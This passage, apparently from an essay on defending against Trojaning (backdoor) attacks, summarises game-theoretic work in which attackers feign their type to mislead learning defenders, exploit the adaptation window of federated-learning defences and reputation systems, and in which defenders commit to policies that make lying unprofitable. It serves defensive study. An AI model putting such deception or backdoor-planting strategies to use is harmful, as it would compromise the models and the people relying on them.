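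The two-test example is a game of this kind. An honest attacker of the first type gains about 1.5, and the company loses about 1. If the attacker pretends to gain 10 from backdoor 1 and 4 from backdoor 2, the company learns to test for backdoor 1 with probability 5/7. The attacker can then plant backdoor 2 and gain about 4.3, while the company loses 2.86. The company has learned nothing useful, but it is no worse off than if it had used the worst-case strategy from the start.

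That reassurance depends on the attacker keeping up the pretence, which Gan and colleagues assume because a sudden change in behaviour would reveal the deception. But an attacker who needs a Trojan to work only once may not mind being found out. A second-type attacker could imitate the first type until the company settled on odds of 1/4, then plant backdoor 1. The company would lose 7.5 on average, far more than the worst-case strategy allows.

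The adaptive defence for federated learning may be open to similar deception. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the attacker improves against a defence that has already adapted, so it doesn't learn to mislead the adaptation. Their server also stops adapting after 100 of the 1,000 rounds it uses for photographs, so an attacker could behave like a different type until then. In the reputation system of Wehbi and colleagues, a participant can similarly behave honestly at first and do more harm later, because the attacker's gain in their model increases with the participant's reputation.

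### Making lies less profitable

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for turning whatever it learns into a strategy. In the guard example, when what the defender has learned calls for guarding each target half the time, the policy could have it guard B only 49% of the time. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must then attack B, the less guarded target, to keep up the pretence. The attacker gets only about 1/2 this way, compared with 3/4 for telling the truth.

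To compare policies, they divide the defender's payoff by what it would have been against an honest attacker of the same type, and take the lowest ratio over all types. They use this measure because no policy can beat the worst-case strategy against an attacker whose gains really are the defender's losses, so a defender judged only by the result against that attacker would have no reason to learn anything. For a finite list of types, their algorithm finds the best policy efficiently, and that policy gives every type a reason to be truthful.

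For an infinite or unknown list, they suggest adding some randomness. When several targets look equally good to the attacker the defender thinks it faces, the defender shifts the odds slightly to steer the attacker towards one of them. It chooses target $i$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\varphi\, u_D(i)},$$

where $u_D(i)$ is the defender's payoff if the attacker goes there and $\varphi$ controls how strongly the defender favours good outcomes. An honest attacker doesn't mind which target this is. A liar usually wants one particular target, and may have to attack a different one.

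Gan and colleagues tested these policies in random games with up to 100 attacker types. When the types were random, a defender who ignored the possibility of lies lost very little. The loss was large when the list of types always included the zero-sum type, which any attacker could then imitate. The best policy recovered much of that loss, sometimes nearly all of it, and the random policy usually did better than ignoring lies but worse than the best policy.

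A defender against Trojaning attacks would almost certainly have to include the zero-sum type in the list of attacker types, since some attackers want to cause as much harm as possible. The defender would also need to observe the same attacker repeatedly, as a federated server might. A buyer who finds one Trojan in one model has only one response to learn from, and the attacker may have intended the Trojan to be found.
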